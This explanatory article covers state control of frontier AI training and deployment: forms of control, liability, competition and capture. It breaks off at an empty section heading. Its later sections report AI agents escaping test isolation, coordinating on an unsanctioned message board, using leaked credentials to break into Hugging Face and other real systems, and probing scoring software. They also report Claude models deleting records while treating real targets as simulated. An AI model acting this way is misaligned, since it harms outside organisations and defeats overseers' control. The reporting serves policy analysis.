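# Government control over the training and deployment of frontier AI systems

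## Training, deployment and the forms of state control

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments control frontier AI when they use state authority to decide, or help decide, how companies build these models and what happens to them afterwards. They can intervene during training, when a company's computers produce the model, and during deployment, when people or other software use it. Their measures range from a duty to notify the authorities to public ownership.

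State control is one part of AI governance. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* defines the field broadly to include norms, processes and institutions as well as laws, and research as well as use. A company's own safety policy therefore counts as governance, but not as state control, because no official enforces it.

The law is unsettled, most visibly in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The presidency remains Republican, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), treats the scope and timing of any new statute as uncertain.

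### A model's life, from chips to updates

Before training a model, the developer chooses a design, gathers and cleans the data, and buys or rents computing power ("compute"), which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. The computation that then trains the model is called the training run. Its size, known as the training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations).

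Most of that computation is pre-training. The model processes an enormous body of text, images or audio, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a set of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

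Post-training then shapes the raw model's behaviour. Developers show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training but much more human labour. During this stage, staff or outside testers also evaluate what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and the developer alternates between adjusting and testing the model until the results are good enough.

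The first users of a frontier AI system are often the developer's own employees. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must also be doing work, such as writing the company's code.

Release means making the model available outside the company. A limited release goes to chosen testers or customers. A general release is open to anyone who signs up, through an app or through a programming interface that lets other firms' software send the model requests. In both cases the weights normally stay on machines that the company controls or rents, so it can withdraw the model. An open-weight release is different in kind, because anyone can download the weights and keep them. (Usage varies.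 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps "release" for access to the base model and calls the launch of a finished product "deployment".)

Release does not freeze a model. Developers go on fine-tuning it, connecting it to new sources of information and changing the filters around it.

### Where control is easy and where it ends

Governments have the most physical leverage over AI near the start of its development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and finds compute by far the easiest to govern. Large computing sites are hard to hide. Even in early 2024, a big one held tens of thousands of chips, drew dozens of megawatts and needed permits, cooling and a grid connection. Owners can cut users off, and officials can count chips and measure their speed. The supply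 chain is also narrow, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

A regulator who has located a data centre may still not know what runs inside it, because most data centres also handle ordinary computing. To learn about a particular training run, the regulator needs the owner or the cloud provider to report it.

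Weights have hardly any of these properties. They are a file that a customer, a thief or a foreign intelligence service can copy, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips. Once a developer has published the weights, the state cannot recall them or control the model, though it can still punish people for what they do with it.

A state can physically control deployment as well as training, as long as the model's weights are not copied elsewhere. A service with millions of users needs thousands of chips in large data centres, and Sastry and colleagues note that more AI compute goes into running models than into training them. A popular hosted model is therefore about as visible, and as easy to switch off, as a training run.

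Two technical developments also weaken control over training. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, and decentralised training spreads the work over many sites. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, both have made many AI projects less dependent on huge central facilities. Distillation requires a stronger model, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself. Control over large computing sites will tend to cover the first model with a given ability but miss some of the later models that copy it.

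### Why training and deployment overlap

Product regulation assumes that a firm finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, that the danger lies in use outside the firm, and that legal duties begin when the product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper trace the idea that training comes first and deployment follows to these assumptions, which fit frontier models poorly.

A model can act on the world while its developer is still working on it. During post-training and evaluation, companies now run models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu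 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If training and deployment are treated as two separate stages, that model was still in development when it affected another company's systems.

Internal deployment also blurs the line between training and deployment. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and some of these systems may never be released. Such a system may be allowed to write experimental code or start training runs. When it does, the same computation both deploys one model and trains the next.

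Updates can also make a model more capable after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time to answer, and less from size alone. A model that passed its tests in March can be noticeably more capable in June under the same name. This makes it harder to rely on a single examination of a model, or on compute thresholds, which impose legal duties based on the amount of compute used in training.

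Legal texts often leave unclear whether "deployment" includes a company's own use of its system, so this is worth checking in any proposal that uses the term. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to mean more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper read the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of 2025, as starting enforcement only when a system leaves the company. California's frontier AI law of the same year, SB 53, expressly covers internal use but leaves key words such as "extensively" undefined.

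### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

State control, strictly speaking, means a government decision that a company is not free to decline. This excludes much of what governments do about AI, including funding, procurement and ordinary liability law. The United States and the European Union have each put about $50 billion into chip-making, but a firm can turn the money down. A ministry buying a model may insist on its own terms, but the seller can refuse them. Liability law makes a company pay once somebody has proved harm in court, but no official decides beforehand what it may build or sell. The distinction is not always clear, because a customer or funder that a company depends on may get its way without giving an order.

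Seven forms of control proper can be ranked by how far an official's judgement replaces the company's. The differences can be illustrated with a hypothetical company, Larkfield, which trains a model called Tern in the spring, lets its engineers use it over the summer, offers it to fifty customers in September and opens it to everyone in November.

| Form of control | During training | Before internal use or release | After release |
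|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Larkfield reports the planned run and its size | It hands over its own test results | It reports serious incidents |
| Setting conditions | It must protect the weights from theft | It must have set safeguards in place | It must watch for misuse and keep a working off-switch |
| Testing | State evaluators examine early versions | They examine the finished Tern | They re-examine major updates |
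| Power to refuse | No run without a permit | No use or release without approval | No major update without approval |
| Power to suspend | An official halts the run | An official halts the engineers' use of Tern | An official orders the service offline |
| Direction | The state sets goals for Tern or allots the chips | It decides who gets access first | It decides which customers lose access |
| Ownership | The state, as owner, decides whether to train | It decides whether to release | It runs or retires the service |

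If Larkfield publishes Tern's weights in December, most of the controls in the last column will no longer apply. Larkfield can still file reports and take down its own service, but it cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

The ranking reflects how much authority each form of control gives the state, not how much of a burden it imposes. A detailed weekly reporting duty may burden Larkfield more than a suspension power that the state never uses.

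Collecting information has the longest record in the United States. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety-test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. State laws have since filled part of the gap. California requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours. According to Kwon and Casper, the weakness is that both states receive the company's summaries rather than the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them.

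Under a regime of conditions, Larkfield can proceed without anyone's approval but is held accountable afterwards if it breaks the rules. American politicians come closest to agreement on this form of control. Crowell & Moring find support in both parties for bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk management framework.

Testing lets officials learn about AI systems without relying on the company's word. The American centre for this work is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built the set with CAISSI, tested about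 30 frontier models on it, and found that they mostly answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

A finding like that does not by itself stop a release. If the law provides only for testing, Larkfield may release Tern the day after it fails. At the federal level, even taking part in testing has been optional, which makes it closer to cooperation than to control. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the text was still secret a month later.

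Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, and American proposals of autumn 2026 differ in what they would license. The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats, would license the building of models. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for "advanced" AI work, decide what counts as "advanced" and have full access to developers' data centres, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A Senate draft would instead apply to the model itself. Negotiators want it to include a power to block models and a duty of care, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care is a liability concept, so one statute may well combine control with ordinary law. Representative Pramila Jayapal's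 charter plan would license the company as well as its riskier products. Any AI firm worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate and to renew that approval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). None of the three is law, and Jayapal's is an outline not yet introduced as a bill.

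A suspension order tells a company to stop offering or using a model that is already in use. It ranks above refusal because it interrupts something people rely on, and it is usually issued quickly. The US government used one in June 2026, when two Anthropic models went offline. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the following month, would give the Department of Homeland Security a standing power of this kind after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Act would cover only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. In Larkfield's case, the power would not exist until September at the earliest.

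Under direction, officials do more than approve or refuse. They tell a private company what to build, whom to serve or which staff may see the weights, while its shareholders keep their shares. Some writers call an accumulation of such instructions soft nationalization. Jayapal's charter leans toward this approach, since it would put a union representative and a public-interest advocate on each company's board and forbid any firm from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

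Ownership is the last form of control, and it adds less than it may seem to. A government with a minority stake in Larkfield may have no say over Tern, while one that owns no shares but controls permits, security clearances and the supply of chips could decide almost everything about it.

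## The general case for state authority, and the case against it

Defenders of state control give much the same reasons for it at both stages, training and deployment. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, offer three. Market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety. Frontier models impose costs on outsiders, possibly more than the developers could ever repay. And democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

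1. Frontier AI can seriously harm people who have no part in making it.
2. The companies that make it do not bear the full cost of that harm.
3. Competition punishes a company that takes more care than its rivals.
4. Companies' voluntary commitments do not hold once they become expensive.
5. The state can do better.
6. People whom frontier AI puts at risk have a right to a say in it.

Therefore the state should have authority over the training and deployment of frontier models.

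Competition between companies and harms they do not pay for are separate reasons to expect too little care from them, so if one is wrong, the other still supports the argument. The right to a say does not depend on the other premises, because it would hold even if every company were careful. The argument does not establish which form of control is best, so someone could accept all of it and still want nothing stronger than a duty to report.

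### Harm to outsiders

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues cited phishing, propaganda and fake pornography as existing harms. More serious harms, such as help with biological weapons or models that escape human control, were still forecasts, and they noted that risk assessments at the time had found no meaningful increase in biological risk.

The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence that outsiders can be harmed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own model evaluations. It eventually found four incidents, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test.

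A compromised server is far less serious than a catastrophe, and people disagree most about how close to catastrophe AI will come. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) suspect that the case for leaving AI to the market depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. They also think that heavy regulation of nuclear power did great damage by keeping dirtier fuels in use. Neither comparison fits AI well, because the same model may be useful like a power station and dangerous like a weapon.

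Some of the best-known critics of central regulation accept that frontier AI can cause serious harm. Dean Ball (2025), for example, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new capabilities. He disagrees that a government agency should do the limiting.

### Who pays for a disaster

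An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party who causes it. An example with invented figures shows why frontier AI might produce a very large one. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, has a model called Tern that carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. Larkfield can pay at most $300 billion before running out of money. A $5 billion safeguard would eliminate the risk.

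| Invented figures | Society | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1,000 billion | $300 billion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% risk | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net effect of buying it | gain of $5 billion | loss of $2 billion |

Larkfield does not buy the safeguard, even if its managers are careful and right about the odds, because bankruptcy limits what the company can lose and the public absorbs the other $700 billion. If a disaster has probability *p* and does harm *H*, and the company can pay at most *W*, a company that considers only its own losses will spend up to *p × W* on prevention, while society would want it to spend up to *p × H*. In this example, safeguards priced between $3 billion and $10 billion are worth buying for society, but Larkfield has no financial reason to buy them.

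Concern for its reputation would not make Larkfield more careful about a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, because the company would already have lost everything. Reputation and the law both matter more for smaller harms. If Tern could cause at most $10 billion of damage, Larkfield could pay in full, and its interests would match the public's as long as courts reliably made it pay. The bankruptcy problem therefore supports state authority over very large risks but gives little support for authority over ordinary ones.

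A company also doesn't collect all the benefits of its work. Suppose installing the safeguard delays Tern by six months, which costs the public $8 billion in benefits that Larkfield could never have charged for. The safeguard then costs society $13 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so society is better off without it. Winter and Bullock similarly doubt that AI's possible harms outweigh its possible benefits, which might include preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war. The externality argument therefore shows that a company's costs and benefits differ from the public's, but further evidence is needed to show that the company is moving too fast.

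### Liability and insurance as substitutes

If the problem is that companies do not pay for the harm they cause, the law could make them pay and let them choose their safeguards. Officials would not have to guess in advance what a safe model requires, and courts could respond to harms as they appeared. This is already the default in the United States. Ball thinks tort law, under which people sue for wrongful injury, almost certainly covers AI developers for at least some harms.

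Larkfield's table, however, already assumes a court that always finds the company liable and takes everything it has. Real courts do worse. Ball reports that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few set precedents, and that juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Roughly half the money paid out reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. If Larkfield expects to escape half the judgments it deserves, its expected loss drops to $1.5 billion and it has even less reason to buy the safeguard.

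Ball mainly objects to holding developers liable for harm that customers do with a model. Nobody can sue the telephone company because a swindler used a telephone. Courts usually ask whether a product's maker could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and for something as general as intelligence, almost any harm is foreseeable. He imagines a world of apes where someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything the drinkers ever do.

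The example is good, but it does not justify leaving developers alone. As Ball says, many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, and legislators protected them because statutes and regulation handle such harms better than lawsuits do. The objection also does not cover harm that a company's own system causes. If a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, Ball would let the victims sue.

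Insurance looks more promising in theory. Suppose the law required Larkfield to carry $1 trillion of cover. An insurer that accepted the 1% risk estimate would charge at least $10 billion without the safeguard and almost nothing with it. Larkfield would then save about $10 billion in premiums by spending $5 billion on the safeguard, and no official would have to choose the safeguard.

For this to work, the insurer must be able to pay out $1 trillion and have some idea of the risk. If it put the risk at 0.1%, it might charge $1 billion, and Larkfield would pay the premium and skip the safeguard. Insurers may also refuse to offer cover. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines and aircraft, among many others, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get it at all. A legal duty to insure is also a form of state control, though a light one, because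 a company cannot decline it.

Liability and insurance thus work best for familiar harms that a company can survive, and are weakest for a first catastrophe, the case that most worries advocates of state control.

### Competition and the careful company

Now suppose that Larkfield's directors count harm to outsiders as their own loss. They will spend $5 billion on the safeguard to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. But if the safeguard delays Tern by a few months, and customers worth $6 billion leave for a rival in the meantime, its total cost rises to $11 billion and even these directors will reject it. If every developer had to install the same safeguard, the customers would have no reason to leave, so the cost would fall back to $5 billion and the directors would be willing to pay it.

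The race argument does not assume that companies are selfish. As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others, so each may go faster than any of them thinks wise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right.

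Such statements are weak evidence on their own, because an executive who wants the whole industry to slow down also wants his rivals to slow down. The companies' financial commitments are stronger evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed over several years. A company with bills of that size needs revenue from new models, so a long pause would be painful however sincere its managers are.

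Free-market advocates reply that competition does a lot of good. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls markets a discovery process and points out that the public had not heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. This is true, and it does not contradict the race argument, because the rivalry that produces better models can also shorten the time spent checking them. The reply does matter for the design of a common rule, because a rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow would end the race partly by driving out smaller competitors.

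Companies could agree to slow down, but competition law makes that risky. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Companies may therefore need at least the state's permission to cooperate. A national rule would still not cover foreign rivals, most importantly those in China.

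### Promises kept and broken

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, became the best-known voluntary commitment in the industry. The company pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which it published on 24 February 2026 and describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far.

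People who had followed the policy disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. A defence posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Both accounts may well be accurate. The dispute matters little to the argument about state authority, because the race argument predicts promises that lapse when rivals fail to match them.

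The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sharply criticizes the new version of the policy but credits the old one with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York later put the idea behind these voluntary frameworks into law.

Later in 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some of their training. That must have been expensive, since a developer keeps paying for chips and staff while a product is delayed. So competition does not make restraint impossible. But the companies made these decisions themselves and could reverse them at any time. In February, Anthropic gave up a written promise to pause, and a few months later it paused part of its training anyway, so its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do. An enforceable rule could still help, because outsiders could rely on it in advance,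 and so could rivals deciding whether to hold back too.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence again relies on company promises. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Under it, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee oversees the results. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. According to Crowell & Moring, its only remark on turning the commitments into law is that this may make sense "over time".

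On 3 December the administration and the companies added dates, which CNA (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" for the board committee to have met. The dates let outsiders see who is late, though there is no penalty for being late. Besides a date, which the December announcement supplies, Rosenbacke and colleagues would want any such promise to include a named person who owns the decision, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that the company has used or tested under observation.

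### Whether officials know enough

Weak promises do not by themselves justify state authority, because the state might do worse. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours "permissionless innovation", which lets developers try things without first asking an official. In Winter and Bullock's summary of his view, the government would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and do little else.

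R Street supports this view with history. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later appointed him to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the Board could not be fixed and helped abolish it.

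R Street uses this history mainly to argue against nationalisation, and it accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a better answer to concerns about AI. The comparison with airlines fits some forms of control much better than others. An agency that licensed training runs would decide who may compete, much as the Board did, while an office that tested models for hacking ability but could not refuse a release would have no such power. The record of central control is therefore stronger evidence against a proposal the more power it gives officials to shape the market.

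A shortage of expertise is a problem for every form of control. Schuett and colleagues concede that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. They propose starting with broad legal principles, letting companies work out how to meet them, and having regulators and outside experts watch closely. This approach assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that broad principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce.

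Ball doubts that governments would pay for even this much. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported that work, but the agency still lacked money and modern computer systems. He also expects a good AI regulator to need AI tools itself, but government agencies tend to adopt new technology late. He is less pessimistic about recruitment, and notes that the American and British AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired capable people.

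But companies often miss important things too. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Officials know even less, which favours giving them better information before asking them to decide what a safe model looks like.

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit to hire experts, build secure testing and acquire flexible legal powers, but to hold off on strict rules until the need is clear. Early rules can miss their target. Congress legislated on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost at once. Rules are also hard to remove. But an agency that starts hiring only when the danger is obvious will be ready years too late.

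The difficulty with their plan is that someone has to decide when the need has become clear, and companies, officials and the public will probably disagree. Winter and Bullock published it in April 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Some readers will take the breach as the signal to act, and others will see it as a contained accident.

### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. This can happen without bribes. Ball describes how officials who depend on companies for technical knowledge find it hard not to defer to them. He is at least as worried about lobbying by lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all have reason to slow down software that competes with them. A single powerful regulator would give them one place to apply pressure.

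Two episodes from 2026 look like early signs of capture, though neither proves it. A draft of Trump's June executive order on testing frontier models gave the government 90 days for its review. Trump delayed signing after the industry objected, and the final order cut the period to 30 days (PPC Land, 2026, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). A shorter review might simply be better. Smaller labs were annoyed by the secrecy of the August testing framework, which the administration had discussed with the largest AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

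The risk of regulatory capture is a serious objection to giving one agency broad powers, but it is a poor defence of self-regulation, because a company that writes its own rules already has the control that capture would give it. Better responses to the risk are narrow powers, published rules and more than one inspector.

### Ball's alternative: private inspectors

Ball builds his own proposal around the last of these. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose one of them, submit to a yearly audit and, once certified, gain protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models. A developer that acted recklessly or deceitfully would lose the protection. If a private body overlooked violations, the commission could revoke its licence, which would immediately end the protection of every developer it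 had certified. Ball intends this threat to keep companies from choosing the most lenient body.

Private bodies could raise money from philanthropists and try new methods, such as audits by AI agents. They could also pass safety information between companies that don't share it directly because they fear antitrust investigations. Their independence would be harder to secure, because many of their experts would come from the industry and might still own shares in it. Ball suggests making these experts sell their shares and limiting how many former industry staff a body may employ.

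Suppose that all of Tern's risk comes from misuse by customers, so that certification spares Larkfield the $3 billion it expects to lose in court. If the private body requires the $5 billion safeguard, Larkfield does better by staying out. It will join only if the required safeguards cost less than $3 billion, and it already had reason to buy those. Certification would be more attractive if it also relieved legal uncertainty, which Ball emphasizes. Still, a voluntary scheme that offers relief from liability gives companies the least reason to join when the potential harms are too large for them to pay for, because liability is weakest there.

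A legislature could fix this by making certification compulsory. That might be sensible, but the scheme would then be state control carried out by private inspectors, not an alternative to state authority.

### A say for the people at risk

Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. Few people would let a grocer veto a new supermarket next door, even though it may ruin the grocer. The claim to a say is more convincing when a company imposes a risk of grave harm on people without asking them. Unlike Larkfield's customers, bystanders cannot leave. Schuett and colleagues argue more broadly that the effect of frontier AI on society as a whole entitles democratic governments to a say in how companies develop and deploy it.

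OpenAI has endorsed a similar position. Fortune (2026) reported that when Trump signed the June order, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said safety frameworks should continue to develop through democratic institutions.

Ball argues against a powerful regulator on democratic grounds. He says that elected legislators should weigh cheaper services for everyone against the livelihoods of lawyers or doctors, because that choice is political, and that they would be tempted to hand it to a supposedly technical agency. He seems right about the large trade-offs, but legislators cannot examine every new model, so they will have to delegate some decisions. Voters can judge those decisions only if they can see the rules, and the public could not read the August testing framework. American models can harm people in other countries just as easily, and those people cannot vote in US elections.

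## Can a model do harm before it is released?

An official who could examine every finished model and refuse its release would address most of the concerns in the previous section. Control over training needs a further reason, which is usually that a check at release would come too late to prevent any harm that occurs before then.

Suppose an official examines Larkfield's model, Tern, in September, just before the first fifty customers get it. By then Tern has been running on Larkfield's computers for months. Someone who argues for earlier control has to show that Tern could do serious harm in those months, and that milder measures, such as better security on Larkfield's systems, would not prevent it.

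Tern could cause harm before release in two ways. It could break into outside computers while Larkfield is still training or testing it, or someone could steal its weights. Two other problems begin in training but cause harm later. Tern could acquire a dangerous ability that nobody at Larkfield expected, which would hurt nobody until it came into use, or it could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Both problems make the September examination less reliable.

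### When training looked like the safest stage

Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) ranked the stages of a model's life by catastrophic risk in *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, which they wrote at the company Gladstone AI with a grant from the US State Department. They ranked training as the least risky stage. They rated testing and internal deployment as a moderate risk, and an ordinary chatbot service, where every conversation starts afresh, as a high one. They rated continuous deployment, in which a system keeps a memory and carries out plans over time, as "very high". They ranked continuous learning, in which the system also updates its memory or parameters as it works, as the riskiest stage.

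The ranking mostly depends on how much contact a model has with the world. In the kind of training that Harris and colleagues had in mind, a model only produces outputs. They thought a very capable model might manipulate even that process and escape, but only "in principle". During testing, it could also try to persuade its testers to give it resources, and after release it would interact with the public.

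Developers now train agents on long tasks with software tools, which is close to what the survey called continuous learning. By the survey's reasoning, part of training now belongs near the top of its list, at least for the risk that people lose control of a system. For deliberate misuse, training still looks safer, because the public has no access to models in training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

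OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in to training runs in May and June. Some tasks depended on files that the agents had no proper way to get. Agents began leaving one another notes in an internal software service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent used a Hugging Face user's leaked credential to look for a missing file.

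OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents' activity. On 27 June its security staff traced suspicious network activity to an evaluation of hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in the software service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

Each agent in the evaluation had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found one another again. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About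 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.)

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They took production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that four other services were affected. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

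Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring software. Most had worked out the hidden data early on, but their messages show that they expected the software to check how they had got it. OpenAI's software did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

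A release check would not have helped here, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage and so would not have applied for approval.

The worst incidents happened during evaluation, however, and the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone. The training incidents were outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with the company. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any important redaction. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of the most serious ones.

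### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers three of the four Claude break-ins, each at a different organisation. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic later found the fourth, which dates from January. All four happened during a type of evaluation that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible.

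| Model | Damage | How the run continued |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Tried repeatedly to abandon the task, but went on attacking |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took one company's credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Identified the company as real, treated it as part of the exercise and went on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security firm's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated and went on |
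| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends. The models had treated real companies as part of an exercise, arguably with good reason. After a longer investigation, Anthropic partly withdrew that view because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run and edited the evidence to make the surroundings look more real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults: a bias towards evidence that justified continuing and a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

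Such incidents seem to be rare. Only six of the roughly 141,000 runs in the first search involved a break-in at a real organisation. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. But the company did the searching, largely with its own models, and its first search missed the January case.

### The training run of 20 September

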